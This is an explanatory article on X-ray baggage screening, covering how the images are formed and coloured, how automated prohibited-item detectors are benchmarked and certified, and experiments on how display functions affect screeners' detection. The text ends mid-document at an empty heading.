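# Automated image filtering in X-ray security screening: its effects on screeners and who answers for its errors

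## From X-rays to the screener's display

Airports, border posts and other guarded sites use X-ray scanners to look inside baggage without opening it. A security officer, the screener, studies the image and either clears the bag or rejects it. Rejected bags usually go to a hand search. Before the screener sees the image, software on every modern scanner calculates and colours it. Newer systems also draw frames around suspicious objects, and some hold back images in which the software found nothing, so nobody looks at them. Automated image filtering covers all of these steps.

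*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that a typical search takes around six seconds. In that time a screener can judge only what the display shows, and a bag's image goes through a good deal of processing before it appears there.

### What the scanner measures

A belt carries a cabin bag in its tray through a tunnel. In the scanner that supplied the images for *STING-BEE* (2025), a paper on baggage-inspection software, the belt moves at 0.22 metres per second. An X-ray source shines through the bag from one side. In the layout Dmitruk, Mazur and colleagues describe, an L-shaped row of detectors on the other side measures the radiation that gets through, and software assembles the readings into a greyscale image.

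How much gets through follows an exponential law. For a single material:

I = I₀ · e^(−μt)

Here I₀ is the intensity that the source emits, I is the intensity that arrives, t is the thickness of the material, and μ is its attenuation coefficient, which measures how strongly it weakens the beam. If one centimetre of a material halves the beam, two centimetres let a quarter through and three an eighth. In *On the impact of using X-ray energy response imagery for object detection*, Bhowmik, Gaus and Breckon (2021) write the coefficient as μ = α(Z, E) · ρ, where ρ is the density of the material and α is a factor that depends on its atomic number Z (the number of protons in each atom) and the X-ray energy E.

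One reading cannot separate these quantities, because a thick stack of paper and a thin sheet of metal can stop the same share of the beam. When objects lie one behind the other, their attenuation adds up, and the detector registers only the total. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *BGM*, contrast this with an ordinary photograph, where each pixel shows one item instead of everything along the ray.

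### Two energies, then colour

A second reading at a different energy partly solves this problem. Two processes weaken the beam at the energies that baggage scanners use. In photoelectric absorption, an atom absorbs the X-ray photon entirely. In Compton scattering, the photon bounces off an electron and leaves the beam. Photoelectric absorption depends steeply on atomic number (Z) and photon energy (E). *XSeg* (2026) gives it as proportional to Z³/E³, and *CRaFT-XDet* (2026) as proportional to Z⁴/E³. Both are rules of thumb, and under either, doubling Z increases absorption at least eightfold. Because photoelectric absorption falls quickly as energy rises, a low-energy image (from a tube at about 80 kilovolts, in *CRaFT-XDet*) mostly reflects atomic number, and a high-energy image (about 140 kilovolts) mostly reflects density.

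Some scanners take both readings at once. BBC Science Focus's *How does an airport scanner work?* describes two detectors, one behind the other, with a filter between them that blocks the low-energy rays.

The arithmetic that follows is short. Taking logarithms turns the exponential law into ln(I₀/I) = μt at each energy. Dividing the low-energy value by the high-energy value cancels the thickness, and since μ contains the density as a plain factor, the density cancels too. What remains is α(Z, low) / α(Z, high), a number that depends on the material alone and that, for most of what people pack, rises with Z. Bhowmik and colleagues give the estimate in terms of the two processes:

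Z_eff = K′ · (μₚ / μ_c)^(1/n)

where μₚ is the photoelectric part of the attenuation, μ_c the Compton part, and K′ and n are constants. Z_eff is an "effective" atomic number, because plastics, foods and alloys are mixtures and have no single Z. Real beams also contain a spread of energies, so the clean cancellation above is an idealisation, and manufacturers calibrate a look-up table from measurements.

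The table then assigns pseudo-colours, artificial hues that represent density and type of material. In the standard scheme that Donnelly and colleagues describe, regions of low atomic number (food, fabric, most explosives) appear orange, those of high atomic number (metals) appear blue, and those in between are often green. Denser regions are darker and more saturated, and regions that no X-rays get through are black.

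It is easy to read too much into these colours, because where objects overlap, the hue reflects an average over everything the ray passes through. Suppose the low-to-high ratio is 1.2 for a paperback and 2.0 for a metal pencil case, and that both weaken the high-energy beam equally. A ray through both gives 1.6, and the software may colour the overlap green although neither object belongs in the green band. The Finnish airport operator Finavia tells passengers that overlapping organic and inorganic items show up green.

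The number of bands is also a design choice. Westminster Group's vendor page *6 Colour Imaging X-Ray* shows the same glass cup as green in a three-colour display and yellow in a six-colour one. The scanners Bhowmik and colleagues used came from three manufacturers and differed in viewing geometry, resolution and colour mapping. The images had also gone through what Liu and colleagues call "proprietary denoising", a cleaning step whose details the manufacturer does not disclose. So even without detection software, a screener sees an image that is based on real measurements but also depends on somebody's choice of bands, hues and amount of smoothing.

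### From many angles to a volume

Most installed scanners produce flat images of this kind, according to *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025). Some add a second view at right angles to the first. Computed tomography (CT) calculates a three-dimensional picture. Security World Market's *New technological advancements in luggage screening powered by AI* describes CT as using hundreds of images taken from slightly different angles.

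Each reading in a CT scan is still a total along one straight line, which *Microlocal analysis of a Compton tomography problem* (2019) describes as a line integral of the attenuation coefficient. The software works back from many such totals to the value at each point. A common method is filtered back-projection, which *X-ray Compton scattering tomography* (2015) also builds on. This method sharpens each set of readings with a mathematical filter, spreads every value back along the line it came from, and adds up the results from all angles. The contributions from different directions reinforce one another where an object lies and largely cancel elsewhere.

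The output is a block of voxels, or three-dimensional pixels. *An Approach for Adaptive Automatic Threat Recognition Within 3D Computed Tomography Images* (2019) uses research data from a medical scanner. Each voxel in that data covers about 1.29 cubic millimetres and holds one number, on a scale where air is 0 and water is 1,024. Software has to turn such numbers into an image before a screener can rotate the bag on the display or step through it slice by slice.

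CT removes much of the overlap that makes flat images hard to read, but it requires more calculation, which can introduce artifacts. Han, Kang and Ye (2018), in *Deep Learning Reconstruction for 9-View Dual Energy CT Baggage Scanner*, worked with a prototype that took only nine views. Standard reconstruction from so few angles produced severe streaks, so they trained a neural network to produce a cleaner volume. Part of such an image is therefore the network's estimate, based on what it learned from other scans.

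### Redraw, mark, withhold

Once an image exists, software can do three different things to what the screener sees.

Software can change how an X-ray image looks while keeping everything in the bag on the display. The scanner in *STING-BEE* offers edge enhancement, separate display modes for high and low penetration, and a magnifier. Pseudo-colour is another example. Whether a given rendering helps screeners find weapons has to be tested experimentally.

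The software can mark suspected items on the X-ray image while still showing the screener the whole bag. The Swiss research centre CASRA surveyed ten vendors of prohibited-items software for its *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023). It found that the products usually put a coloured box around a suspected item, sometimes with a sound. Most can also name the category, such as knife or gun, but few vendors show the software's confidence by default. For flat X-ray images, the software typically runs on a separate computer connected between the scanner and the monitor.

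The software can also withhold images. In alarm-only viewing, the screener sees an image only if the software raised an alarm on it, and bags without an alarm continue unseen. Hold-baggage screening has worked this way for years, according to Airport Industry-News' *Smiths Detection new automatic object recognition software*. The practice is newer at passenger checkpoints. This is the largest change of the three, because a screener can ignore a poor colour scheme or a wrong box but can't check an image the software doesn't show.

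### Two kinds of detector, two kinds of procedure

Two types of detector raise the alarms. An explosive detection system (EDS) measures material. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2023/566* (2023) requires it to raise an alarm for specified quantities of explosive, whatever their shape, position or orientation, and also when an item prevents the analysis. Regulators call the cabin-baggage type EDSCB. Prohibited-items software (APID, or APIDS in the industry) recognises objects such as guns, knives and tools, and relies on their shape as well, according to CASRA.

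One machine can carry both explosives detection and prohibited-item detection. The European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of European states that runs a testing programme for security equipment, publishes a separate list for each. ECAC enters the Analogic ConneCT, a CT scanner, under its manufacturer's name in the explosives list (ECAC, 2026) and pairs it with an algorithm from another company, SeeTrue, in the prohibited items list (ECAC, 2026).

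Procedure determines what happens after an alarm. Under automatic referral, the bag goes to a further check, such as a hand search or a swab for explosive traces, and the screener is not allowed to clear it from the image. The EU regulation requires this for EDS alarms, except on equipment that airports installed before July 2023 and use without APID software. APID alarms, however, are resolved by the screener, who may do so on the display if satisfied that the object is harmless.

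Under alarm-only viewing, no human judges the bags without an alarm, while under automatic referral, no one judges the images of bags with one. People confuse the two, perhaps because both reduce the screener's role. If an airport applied both to every alarm, no one would judge images at all. The EU rules keep some human involvement. With ordinary X-ray equipment, a screener must view each image. With EDS equipment, APID software may analyse the image instead, in which case the screener handles only the APID alarms.

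### Who shapes the result

By the time the bag reaches a decision, at least seven parties have had a hand in it.

- The software developer chooses the training images, the objects the software should recognise and how readily it raises an alarm.
- The scanner manufacturer controls the measurement, the reconstruction and the standard colours, and often whether another company's software can connect.
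- The testing body measures whether a particular configuration meets the performance standard.
- The regulator sets that standard, approves equipment and lays down which images a person must view.
- The airport or screening company buys the equipment, picks a permitted procedure and decides on staffing and training.
- The supervisor assigns screeners to positions, watches over their work and takes the doubtful cases.
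- The screener clears or rejects the bags that reach the display and resolves the alarms that the rules leave open.

The parties are often hard to tell apart in practice. Airport Industry-News' *Fraport deploys AI item detection systems at Frankfurt Airport* reports that the airport operator and the German Federal Police introduced APID software together at Frankfurt, and that checkpoint staff make the final decision.

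Press reports also fail to distinguish testing from approval. Bielby (2026), in *Smiths Detection’s automated prohibited items detector gains ECAC certification*, describes the product as approved for alarm-only work. But ECAC states in its *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* that its evaluation is not an approval or certification, and that each state's own authority remains responsible for those. In Britain, for instance, the Department for Transport's *Explosive detection systems for cabin baggage (EDSCB)* lists three standards of explosives detector and lets airports use only the first without special permission.

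A test result also applies only to specific hardware, an algorithm version, particular trays and a written concept of operations, not to everything sold under a product name. In April ECAC (2026) listed one version of the Smiths algorithm. By late July the entry had a second version, more trays and a note that ECAC's management group had endorsed a configuration change as not affecting detection.

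### Measuring detection

A decision about a bag has four possible outcomes. Flagging a bag that contains a prohibited item is a hit, and passing it is a miss. Flagging a harmless bag is a false alarm, and passing it is a correct rejection. The hit rate (H) is the share of bags with a prohibited item that the screener or software flags, and the false alarm rate (FA) is the share of harmless bags flagged.

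Neither number means much alone, since anyone can reach a hit rate of 100% by rejecting every bag. Researchers therefore combine the two into a measure of sensitivity, d′:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution. A screener with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 5% has d′ = 1.28 − (−1.64), or about 2.9. A colleague with rates of 95% and 10% has the same d′, so on this measure the two are equally good at telling harmful bags from harmless ones, but the colleague is more inclined to call a bag harmful.

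That reading may be wrong for baggage. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 professional screeners judge images twice, once as usual and once with instructions to reject more readily. Their ability should not have changed, yet d′ fell. A related measure held steady:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) · [z(H) − s · z(FA)]

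with s at 0.6. The slope s allows for the fact that bags with prohibited items differ more among themselves than harmless bags do. A second experiment with 124 screeners put s at 0.5, and Sterchi and colleagues recommend reporting d_a with that value next to d′. For the two screeners above, d_a comes to about 2.7 and 2.9, so the supposedly equal colleague is in fact slightly better. When a study reports only d′ and its software also changed how readily people rejected bags, the comparison deserves some suspicion.

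Two further quantities matter at a checkpoint. Prevalence (p) is the share of bags that contain a prohibited item. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are true:

PPV = p·H / (p·H + (1 − p)·FA)

The vendors in CASRA's survey mostly reported detection rates above 80%, often above 90%, and false alarm rates that averaged below 5%. CASRA cautions that these figures were not measured on a common set of items. As an illustration, suppose a system with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate screens a million bags, and one bag in 10,000 contains the kind of item in question.

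| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Prohibited item | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| No prohibited item | 49,995 | 949,905 | 999,900 |

Of the 50,085 alarms, 90 are true, which is a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.18%, or one true alarm in about 557. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1% raises this only to one in 112, because there are so many harmless bags that even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than true ones. PPV will be higher for items that passengers often forget to take out of their bags, and far lower for bombs.

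Experiments usually cannot reproduce this. In the first study by Sterchi and colleagues, 64 of the 128 images contained a prohibited item. At that prevalence, about 95% of the alarms would be true with the same hit and false alarm rates.

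## Tests of the detection software on its own

Prohibited-items software (APID) learns from examples. Annotators draw a box around every knife, gun or bottle in thousands of X-ray images and name the object. A neural network then processes each image and outputs its own boxes, each with a class name and a confidence value between 0 and 1. The training program repeatedly measures how far these boxes are from the annotators' and adjusts the network's weights slightly to shrink the difference. The network in *CRaFT-XDet* has 29.2 million weights.

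Labelled images take a long time to produce. *Taming Generative Synthetic Data for X-ray Prohibited Item Detection* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that collecting a single image can take up to a minute, and the image then needs several rounds of labelling. Researchers spent about 3,109 hours packing and scanning bags and labelling the images for STCray, the dataset that accompanies *STING-BEE*, or roughly four minutes for each of its 46,642 images.

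### Choosing the alarm threshold

A confidence value doesn't raise an alarm by itself. Somebody has to choose a cut-off, the alarm threshold, and the software flags only the boxes above it. A lower threshold catches more weapons and also flags more harmless objects. As an illustration, take software with a sensitivity (d′) of 3 and assume that the statistical model behind d′ holds:

| Alarm threshold | Harmless bags flagged, per 1,000 | Prohibited items missed, per 100 |
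|---|---:|---:|
| Very high | 1 | 54 |
| High | 10 | 25 |
| Medium | 50 | 9 |
| Low | 100 | 4 |

This product can catch 96% of prohibited items or flag only one harmless bag in 1,000, but not both at once.

### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers who compare detectors on public datasets mostly avoid picking a threshold. Their usual score, mean average precision (mAP), summarises performance over all of them. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* sets out the calculation, which starts by asking whether a box is in the right place. For the software's box A and the annotator's box B, the overlap is

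IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

or the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. The common minimum is 0.5. Two boxes of equal size reach it when one sits a third of its width to the side of the other.

Precision is the share of the software's boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the software finds, which is a hit rate counted by object instead of by bag. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. Average precision is the mean precision over recall levels from 0 to 1 for one class of item, and mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of those values over all classes.

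On SIXray, a dataset of images from subway stations, the 2026 preprint *CRaFT-XDet* reports an mAP of 93.9% at the 0.5 minimum and 80.2% when averaged over stricter minimums up to 0.95. When the detector only had to find threats, not name them, its recall was also 93.9%, so it missed about one in sixteen.

A mean average precision (mAP) score is hard to turn into anything an airport could use. The average includes thresholds at which no checkpoint would operate. The score also penalises the software for drawing a box in the wrong part of a bag that does contain a prohibited item, although under alarm-only viewing that box would still have sent the bag's image to a screener.

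Among newer datasets, STCray (2025) covers items from nail cutters to explosives and includes a written description of each image. *XSeg* (2026) outlines objects pixel by pixel. *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection* (Takele, Velayudhan and colleagues, 2026) introduces IEDXray, which uses inert stand-ins for explosives. The table also includes SIXray and EDS, a 2022 dataset that researchers use to test software across scanners.

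| Dataset | Images | Item classes | Harmless images |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| STCray | 46,642 | 21 | 949 |
| XSeg | 98,644 | 30 | None |
| IEDXray | 17,360 | 9 | Some |
| SIXray | 1,059,231 | 6 | 1,050,302 |
| EDS | 14,219 | 10 | None |

Benchmarks can also test different tasks. The model in *XSeg* outlines an item after a user has clicked on it, so its score measures how well it traces a known object. Raising an alarm depends on finding the object, which this score does not measure.

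### How a benchmark differs from a checkpoint

*Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* gives an overview of fifteen datasets, all of which consist of flat images. But every scanner on ECAC's July 2026 list for prohibited-items software is a CT machine. The published scores therefore have little bearing on the officially tested products.

Another problem is that about 98% of the images in STCray contain a prohibited item, and only 349 of its 16,598 test images are harmless. A detector that raised no false alarms on those 349 could still have an actual false alarm rate as high as 0.9% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which would mean up to 9,000 false alarms per million harmless bags.

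SIXray is much closer to reality, with prohibited items in 0.85% of its images, but some of its labels are wrong. Other researchers rechecked the roughly one million images labelled harmless and found 2,578 that contained a prohibited item. Software that correctly flagged one of these would have been marked wrong. The corrected version used in the 2025 comparison has only 11,401 images, about as many as contain a prohibited item in the full dataset, so it has largely lost the realistic prevalence.

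Researchers also remove some images from their datasets. For *XSeg*, they started with about 150,000 images, dropped the smallest ones and discarded most of those that a sharpness test marked as noisy. Takele and colleagues also excluded poor-quality images. This makes sense for training, but at a checkpoint the software has to assess noisy images too.

Takele and colleagues split the IEDXray images by physical device, so no assembled device appears in both the training and test sets. This rule is stricter than usual. Without it, a network can score well by recognising a particular object it has already seen from another angle.

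### Another scanner, another item

Manufacturers choose their own colours and image processing, so software trained on one scanner's images may do badly on another's. *XSeg* describes the retraining this requires as costly. EDS was built to measure this problem. Its creators packed bags with ten kinds of everyday object, such as knives, lighters and laptops, and scanned them on three machines. The 2025 comparison attributes the differences in the images' colour, depth and texture to the machines' specifications and wear. Software might therefore do worse even on the scanner it was trained on as that scanner wears.

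In *ALDI-ray*, Heidari, Wang and Zuo (2025) trained detectors on images from one EDS machine and tested them on images from another, in all six combinations. A standard detector averaged 40.2% mAP. They then adapted the detector with unlabelled images from the new machine. A "teacher" copy of the network predicts what each image contains, and a "student" copy learns to make the same prediction from a more heavily altered version of the image. Adaptation raised the average to 56.4%, and to about 72.5% with a more modern type of network.

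The results vary widely by item. After adaptation, the detector's average precision rose from 16.5% to 41.4% for knives but fell from 85.2% to 77.1% for umbrellas.

Heidari and colleagues don't report how each detector performs on the scanner it was trained on, so these figures don't show how much performance is lost by changing scanners. Their method also improves training in general, which may account for part of the gain. Still, the gap between scanners is probably large, since a procedure designed to bridge it produced a gain of 16 points.

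*CRaFT-XDet* claims to generalise, without any adaptation, from SIXray to two other datasets, one of them HiXray. This would be an odd result if taken literally, because SIXray's classes are guns, knives and tools, while HiXray's are items such as laptops, phones, water and power banks.

A detector that learned to recognize only the first group has no category for the second, so the preprint's summary doesn't explain the claim fully enough. The researchers also had no record of which scanner produced each image, so they grouped images with similar backgrounds and treated each group as a scanner.

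The same gap appears whenever a class of item is absent from the training data. The network can assign only the classes it learned, so a new kind of object raises an alarm only if it resembles an old one. *STING-BEE* gives the example of a detector trained on handguns that may fail on rifles, though it bases this on earlier work and gives no figure. Commercial products have similar limits. Bielby describes the Smiths software as flagging "defined" prohibited items.

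### Synthetic images

Researchers can get more training data by creating artificial images. An older method pastes the X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a harmless bag, much as threat image projection (TIP) does to test screeners. Sun and colleagues use an image generator instead. Their program selects a region in a real X-ray image, gives the generator the name of an item and has it repaint that region. A second network then finds the exact outline of the new object and corrects the label. Because the generated items came out too clear, the program also blends some of the bag's other contents over them.

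Detectors trained with these synthetic images scored a modest 1.2% higher in mAP than detectors trained with earlier kinds of synthetic image. Sun and colleagues present the images as a supplement to real ones.

Real CT images are even scarcer. In 2026 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) released 250 synthetic CT images of carry-on bags, produced by the company Cignal. A DHS programme manager quoted in HSToday's *DHS Science and Technology Directorate Launches Synthetic Baggage Image Tool* explains that few suitable images exist and that developers must be vetted to see them. Scanner manufacturers and independent developers can request the new set from Cignal, according to FedScoop's *DHS taps dataset of baggage images to improve TSA scans*.

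DHS hopes for fewer false alarms and shorter queues. Neither article reports a test of whether software trained on these images does better on real bags. Each image is a whole three-dimensional scan, but with 250 images, the set seems more useful for getting newcomers started than for training a finished product.

### The European test

Benchmark scores play no formal part in approval. In Europe, approval depends on ECAC's Common Evaluation Process, in which national test centres measure equipment against ECAC and EU performance standards. Equipment that passes automatically becomes eligible for an "EU Stamp". ECAC names France, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom as contributors, and the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) joined as an associated authority in June 2025.

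Older slides on the website of ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation agency, describe the steps. A manufacturer requests a test, and ECAC assigns the equipment to a test centre, which tests it by a common method and writes a report. ECAC's management group endorses the report, and equipment that meets the standard goes on a public list. Equipment that fails is not listed, so outsiders can't tell how many products have failed or how many attempts a listed product needed.

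The July 2026 list for prohibited-items software has two entries, both at "Standard 1":

| | SeeTrue | Smiths Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | 41.11.0 | 20-72-11 and 20-78-41 |
| Scanner | Analogic ConneCT, Rapiscan 920CT | HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX, CTiX Model S |
| Trays | Three part numbers | Six part numbers |
| Operating procedure | Test ConOps V1.1, January 2023 | Document 95596016 |

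The result applies to the whole configuration listed in the column. SeeTrue's software on a Smiths scanner would be a new configuration, and so would version 41.12 on the same scanner. ECAC identifies the operating procedure only by a title or number, so the list doesn't show what screeners must do.

### When a tray changes

Listing trays by part number is useful because the X-rays pass through the tray as well as the bag, so a tray with a thicker base or a different rim changes every image. Measurements are needed to determine whether the change is large enough to affect detection.

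The same question arises with new software, but for a different reason. Retraining changes millions of weights at once, and the software can get worse on one item even when its average performance improves, as happened with umbrellas in *ALDI-ray*.

A full test after every change would take a lot of laboratory time, and ECAC (2025) already reports work on "test capacity challenges". ECAC (2022) describes a less demanding procedure in a letter to Smiths about the company's explosives detection. After a request to add a lighter model of the CTiX scanner to eight groups of tested configurations, a German test centre reviewed evidence that Smiths itself had supplied, and the management group then agreed that the change did not affect detection. For trays, ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process of security equipment developments* (2022) mentions a separate "tray equivalence protocol".

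In July 2026, Passenger Terminal Today reported that the Italian civil aviation authority, ENAC, had certified the Smiths software for use with two more trays, OneTray and Cassioli, at all Italian airports. ENAC evaluated automatic detection with both trays and found it equivalent to detection with a Smiths reference tray.

Neither tray appears on the list that ECAC published eight days later, so this national decision goes beyond the European list. Both trays appear in the 2022 letter as accepted for explosives detection on the same scanner. That acceptance evidently did not extend to prohibited items, which is reasonable, since the two kinds of software detect different things.

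The strength of the "equivalent" finding depends on the number of test scans and the difference ENAC was prepared to tolerate, and the article gives neither. If the software's true detection rate were 90% in both trays, 100 independent scans with each could easily show a gap of up to eight percentage points by chance. A test of that size would usually miss a real loss of three or four points.

### What a pass tells the public

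A pass means that a laboratory other than the vendor's has tested a specific configuration, or reviewed evidence about a change to it, and found that the configuration met a minimum standard. No benchmark paper provides this assurance for a product in use.

But the pass marks are secret, and the list gives no scores. Software that just met a required hit rate of 80% would miss 20 of every 100 prohibited items, while software that just met 95% would miss five. The public can't tell which of these is closer to the truth, which items the test included, or whether SeeTrue's product did better than Smiths'. There is an obvious case for some secrecy, because detailed results might help people deceive the detectors.

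Company announcements add little evidence. Smiths Detection (2024) called itself the "first and only supplier" with Dutch national approval, after tests by the research organisation TNO. SeeTrue (2026) says it received Dutch certification in April 2025, and in January 2026 it called its software the "first and only" product with ECAC certification for use with the Analogic ConneCT and Rapiscan 920CT.

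SeeTrue (2026) announced in July that its software had become the first AI product to receive TSA certification for use with the Analogic ConneCT. The company says the software meets TSA's detection standard but doesn't give a hit rate, a false alarm rate or the items covered. It also treats the American certification and the European result as separate achievements, so the two standards may not require the same performance.

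## Experiments on how the image is drawn

ECAC's equipment tests don't measure how well screeners perform. To study that, researchers show groups of screeners the same bags, drawn differently for each group, and compare the results. If the groups are equally skilled, any difference in detection beyond chance comes from the display. Researchers often withhold the scores for security reasons and publish only the direction and size of the differences, which limits what outsiders can learn from these experiments.

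### Viewing angle, overlap and clutter

An item can be hard to see because of the angle from which it appears, the objects that overlap it, or the clutter in the rest of the bag. Bolfing, Halbherr and Schwaninger (2008) tested all three in *How Image Based Factors and Human Factors Contribute to Threat Detection Performance*. They placed each of 64 prohibited items (guns, knives, improvised bombs and others) in 16 images that combined easy and hard levels of angle, overlap, bag complexity and bag size. Each bag also appeared without the prohibited item, for a total of 2,048 images. Ninety professional screeners from two European airports judged them.

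The program measured overlap by comparing the bag's image with and without the item:

SP = C − √( Σ (I_with − I_without)² )

The sum runs over all pixels, I is a pixel's brightness and C is a constant. An item under dense objects barely changes the image, so its overlap score (SP) is high. Clutter was the amount of fine detail in the image, and opacity was the share of the bag that appeared nearly black.

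Greater overlap correlated with lower sensitivity (d′), with coefficients from −0.38 for bombs to −0.68 for the mixed category of other items. More difficult views also correlated with lower sensitivity, from −0.36 for bombs to −0.85 for other items. Clutter alone had almost no correlation with sensitivity (no stronger than −0.09), while opacity had a somewhat stronger negative correlation (up to −0.30).

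The figures for angle and overlap are probably too high. Bolfing and colleagues calculated the difficulty of a view from how well screeners detected the same item in the same view in other bags. If screeners miss an unfamiliar object from every side, all its views would therefore count as difficult. The overlap formula has a similar problem, because a small or thin item changes few pixels, as a heavily overlapped one does.

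Training hours and age together accounted for 69% of the variation in d′ between screeners, about as much as the image factors accounted for between images (68%). Training hours were not assigned, so the link between training and d′ may partly reflect more motivated screeners training more.

Donnelly and colleagues describe laboratory experiments that tested the effect of overlap more directly. With opaque objects, viewers missed more targets and answered more slowly as overlap increased. Transparent objects, which resemble those in X-ray images, produced the same pattern, but searches at high overlap took even longer, probably because all the outlines remain visible and the viewer has to work out which ones belong together.

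### Colour and enhancement functions

Pseudo-colour should help with overlapping objects, since it separates materials that a grey image would merge. But an early colouring program made detection worse because its opaque colours covered parts of objects, according to *Do "Image Enhancement" Functions Really Enhance X-Ray Image Interpretation?* by Michel, Koller and colleagues (2007).

Michel and colleagues tested greyscale and eight other image functions that screeners can switch on at the scanner. They randomly divided 443 cabin-baggage screeners at a European airport into ten groups. Nine groups each saw every image through a different function, and the tenth saw the ordinary colour image. The test had 256 bags, half of them with a prohibited item, and each image disappeared after ten seconds. Everyone then repeated the test with the ordinary image, and the groups did equally well, so the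 differences between them in the first test came from the display.

The experiment used a measure called A′, which like d′ combines the hit rate (H) and the false alarm rate (FA):

A′ = 0.5 + (H − FA)(1 + H − FA) / (4H(1 − FA))

On this measure, guessing scores 0.5 and perfect performance scores 1. A hit rate of 90% with a false alarm rate of 5% scores 0.96, and so does a hit rate of 95% with a false alarm rate of 10%. These two results also have equal d′.

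Screeners detected all four kinds of item best with the ordinary image. The choice of display accounted for 46% of the variation in their scores overall and 64% for guns.

| Function | Change to the image | Effect compared with the ordinary image |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | Removes colour, keeps brightness | Worse, but less so for guns |
| Metal only | Fades organic material | Much worse for bombs |
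| Organic stripping | Fades organic material, keeps mixed areas green | Similar to metal only |
| Metal stripping | Removes metal, keeps organic material behind it | Much worse for guns and knives, little change for bombs |
| Organic only | Turns metal grey and drops some mixed areas | Worse, and probably a poorer choice than metal stripping |
| Negative | Reverses light and dark | Worse |
| Brighter or darker | Shifts the brightness of the whole image | Worse, especially when darker |
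| Local contrast adjustment | Gives every area a medium brightness | Worse |

Most of these results follow from what the items are made of. A function that removes metal also removes most of a gun, and one that fades organic material fades the explosive in a bomb. Greyscale harmed gun detection less because guns show up as dark shapes even without colour.

A second experiment tested 83 hold-baggage screeners on 200 images, half of which contained a bomb, and compared five functions with the ordinary image. Screeners again performed best with the ordinary image, and they performed substantially worse with organic stripping and the negative image. Each group had only 10 to 17 people.

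In an earlier American study by Klock, which Michel and colleagues summarise, black and white was among the best of the functions tested. This need not contradict Michel and colleagues' finding on greyscale, because Klock compared black and white only with other altered images, not with the ordinary colour image. Michel and colleagues did not include edge sharpening among their nine functions, so their experiment is not evidence for or against it.

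These results don't justify removing the buttons from airports. Screeners had trained mostly with the ordinary image, and Michel and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of this familiarity from that of image quality. The experiment also required people to judge every bag through one function, whereas at work a screener can look at the normal image first and then strip out the metal to check one dark area. That second look might help even if the same function is a poor way to view whole bags.

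Research on visual search is another reason to be cautious about colour. Screeners have to look both for orange areas, which may be explosives, and for blue or black ones, which may be weapons. In the experiments that Donnelly and colleagues review, people searching for one colour rarely looked at objects in very different colours. People searching for two colours looked at such objects much more often and searched more slowly. People also relied less on colour when most objects in the target colour were harmless, as is normal in baggage. Colour may therefore help screeners more in recognising objects than in finding them.

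### More views, movement and rotation

Changing the colours doesn't change the viewing angle or the overlap between objects, but adding a second view can change both. Mendes, Schwaninger and Michel (2013), in *Can laptops be left inside passenger bags if motion imaging is used*, tested a scanner that takes five views, spread over 50 degrees, and plays them as a short sequence. Eighty professional screeners worked in four groups of 20, one for each combination of image type (single or moving) and laptop placement (inside the bag or separate). Each of 96 bags appeared once with a prohibited item and once without.

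Movement improved detection (A′) slightly, accounting for 6% of the variation in scores after allowing for the other factors. Whether the laptop was in the bag mattered far more, accounting for about 59% on the same measure. The moving image made up for a laptop left in the bag only when the item was a gun, perhaps because a gun's outline changes more than most when it turns.

The extra views also slowed screeners down when the bags contained laptops. Those with moving images spent 744 seconds longer on the test than those with single images. This added nearly four seconds per image, a large increase given that a typical search takes around six seconds.

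With computed tomography (CT), screeners can turn the volume to any angle and remove layers that cover an object. Latscha, Merks and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting bombs in hold baggage*, randomly assigned 51 professional hold-baggage screeners to rotatable images or to two fixed views of the same bags, with equal image quality. The test had 256 images, half with a bomb. The hit rate and the sensitivity measures d′ and d_a were higher with the rotatable images, and the false alarm rate did not differ significantly. Because d_a was higher, a greater readiness to reject bags can't easily explain the result.

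The advantage was especially valuable in complex bags, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 35* (2026). Viewing took longer on average, but the increase was clear only for harmless complex bags. CASRA still calls CT screening more efficient overall, because the software on CT systems raises fewer false alarms and so sends fewer bags to a screener. Both groups in the experiment judged the same set of bags, so that argument depends on data from outside the experiment.

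Real CT images have often been less sharp than flat ones. In *Detecting Bombs in X-Ray Images of Hold Baggage*, Hättenschwiler, Mendes and Schwaninger (2019) compared the two types using images from systems in use at airports, without equalising their quality. They gave 84 professional screeners 256 bags, half with a bomb, and up to 90 seconds for each image. Detection (d′) was similar with both displays. Together with the later result, this suggests that the benefits of rotation and slicing roughly offset the lower sharpness.

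Adrian Schwaninger co-wrote every study above for which this section gives the number of screeners. He chairs CASRA, which sells training simulators for such displays, so results from other groups are useful. *Time on Task Effects during Interactive Visual Search* reports two experiments from February 2023 with 695 participants in total, who searched either two fixed views or a simulated display that let them rotate and enlarge the image. Those who used the simulated display were more accurate but slower, as in the experiments with professionals.

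Donnelly and colleagues suggest that a screener who notices something suspicious in an early slice may follow it through the volume and miss another object that appears later. They know of only one study that tested anything similar. An experiment with at most one bomb per bag wouldn't reveal this problem if the distraction came from a second prohibited item.

### Adding an object that is not there

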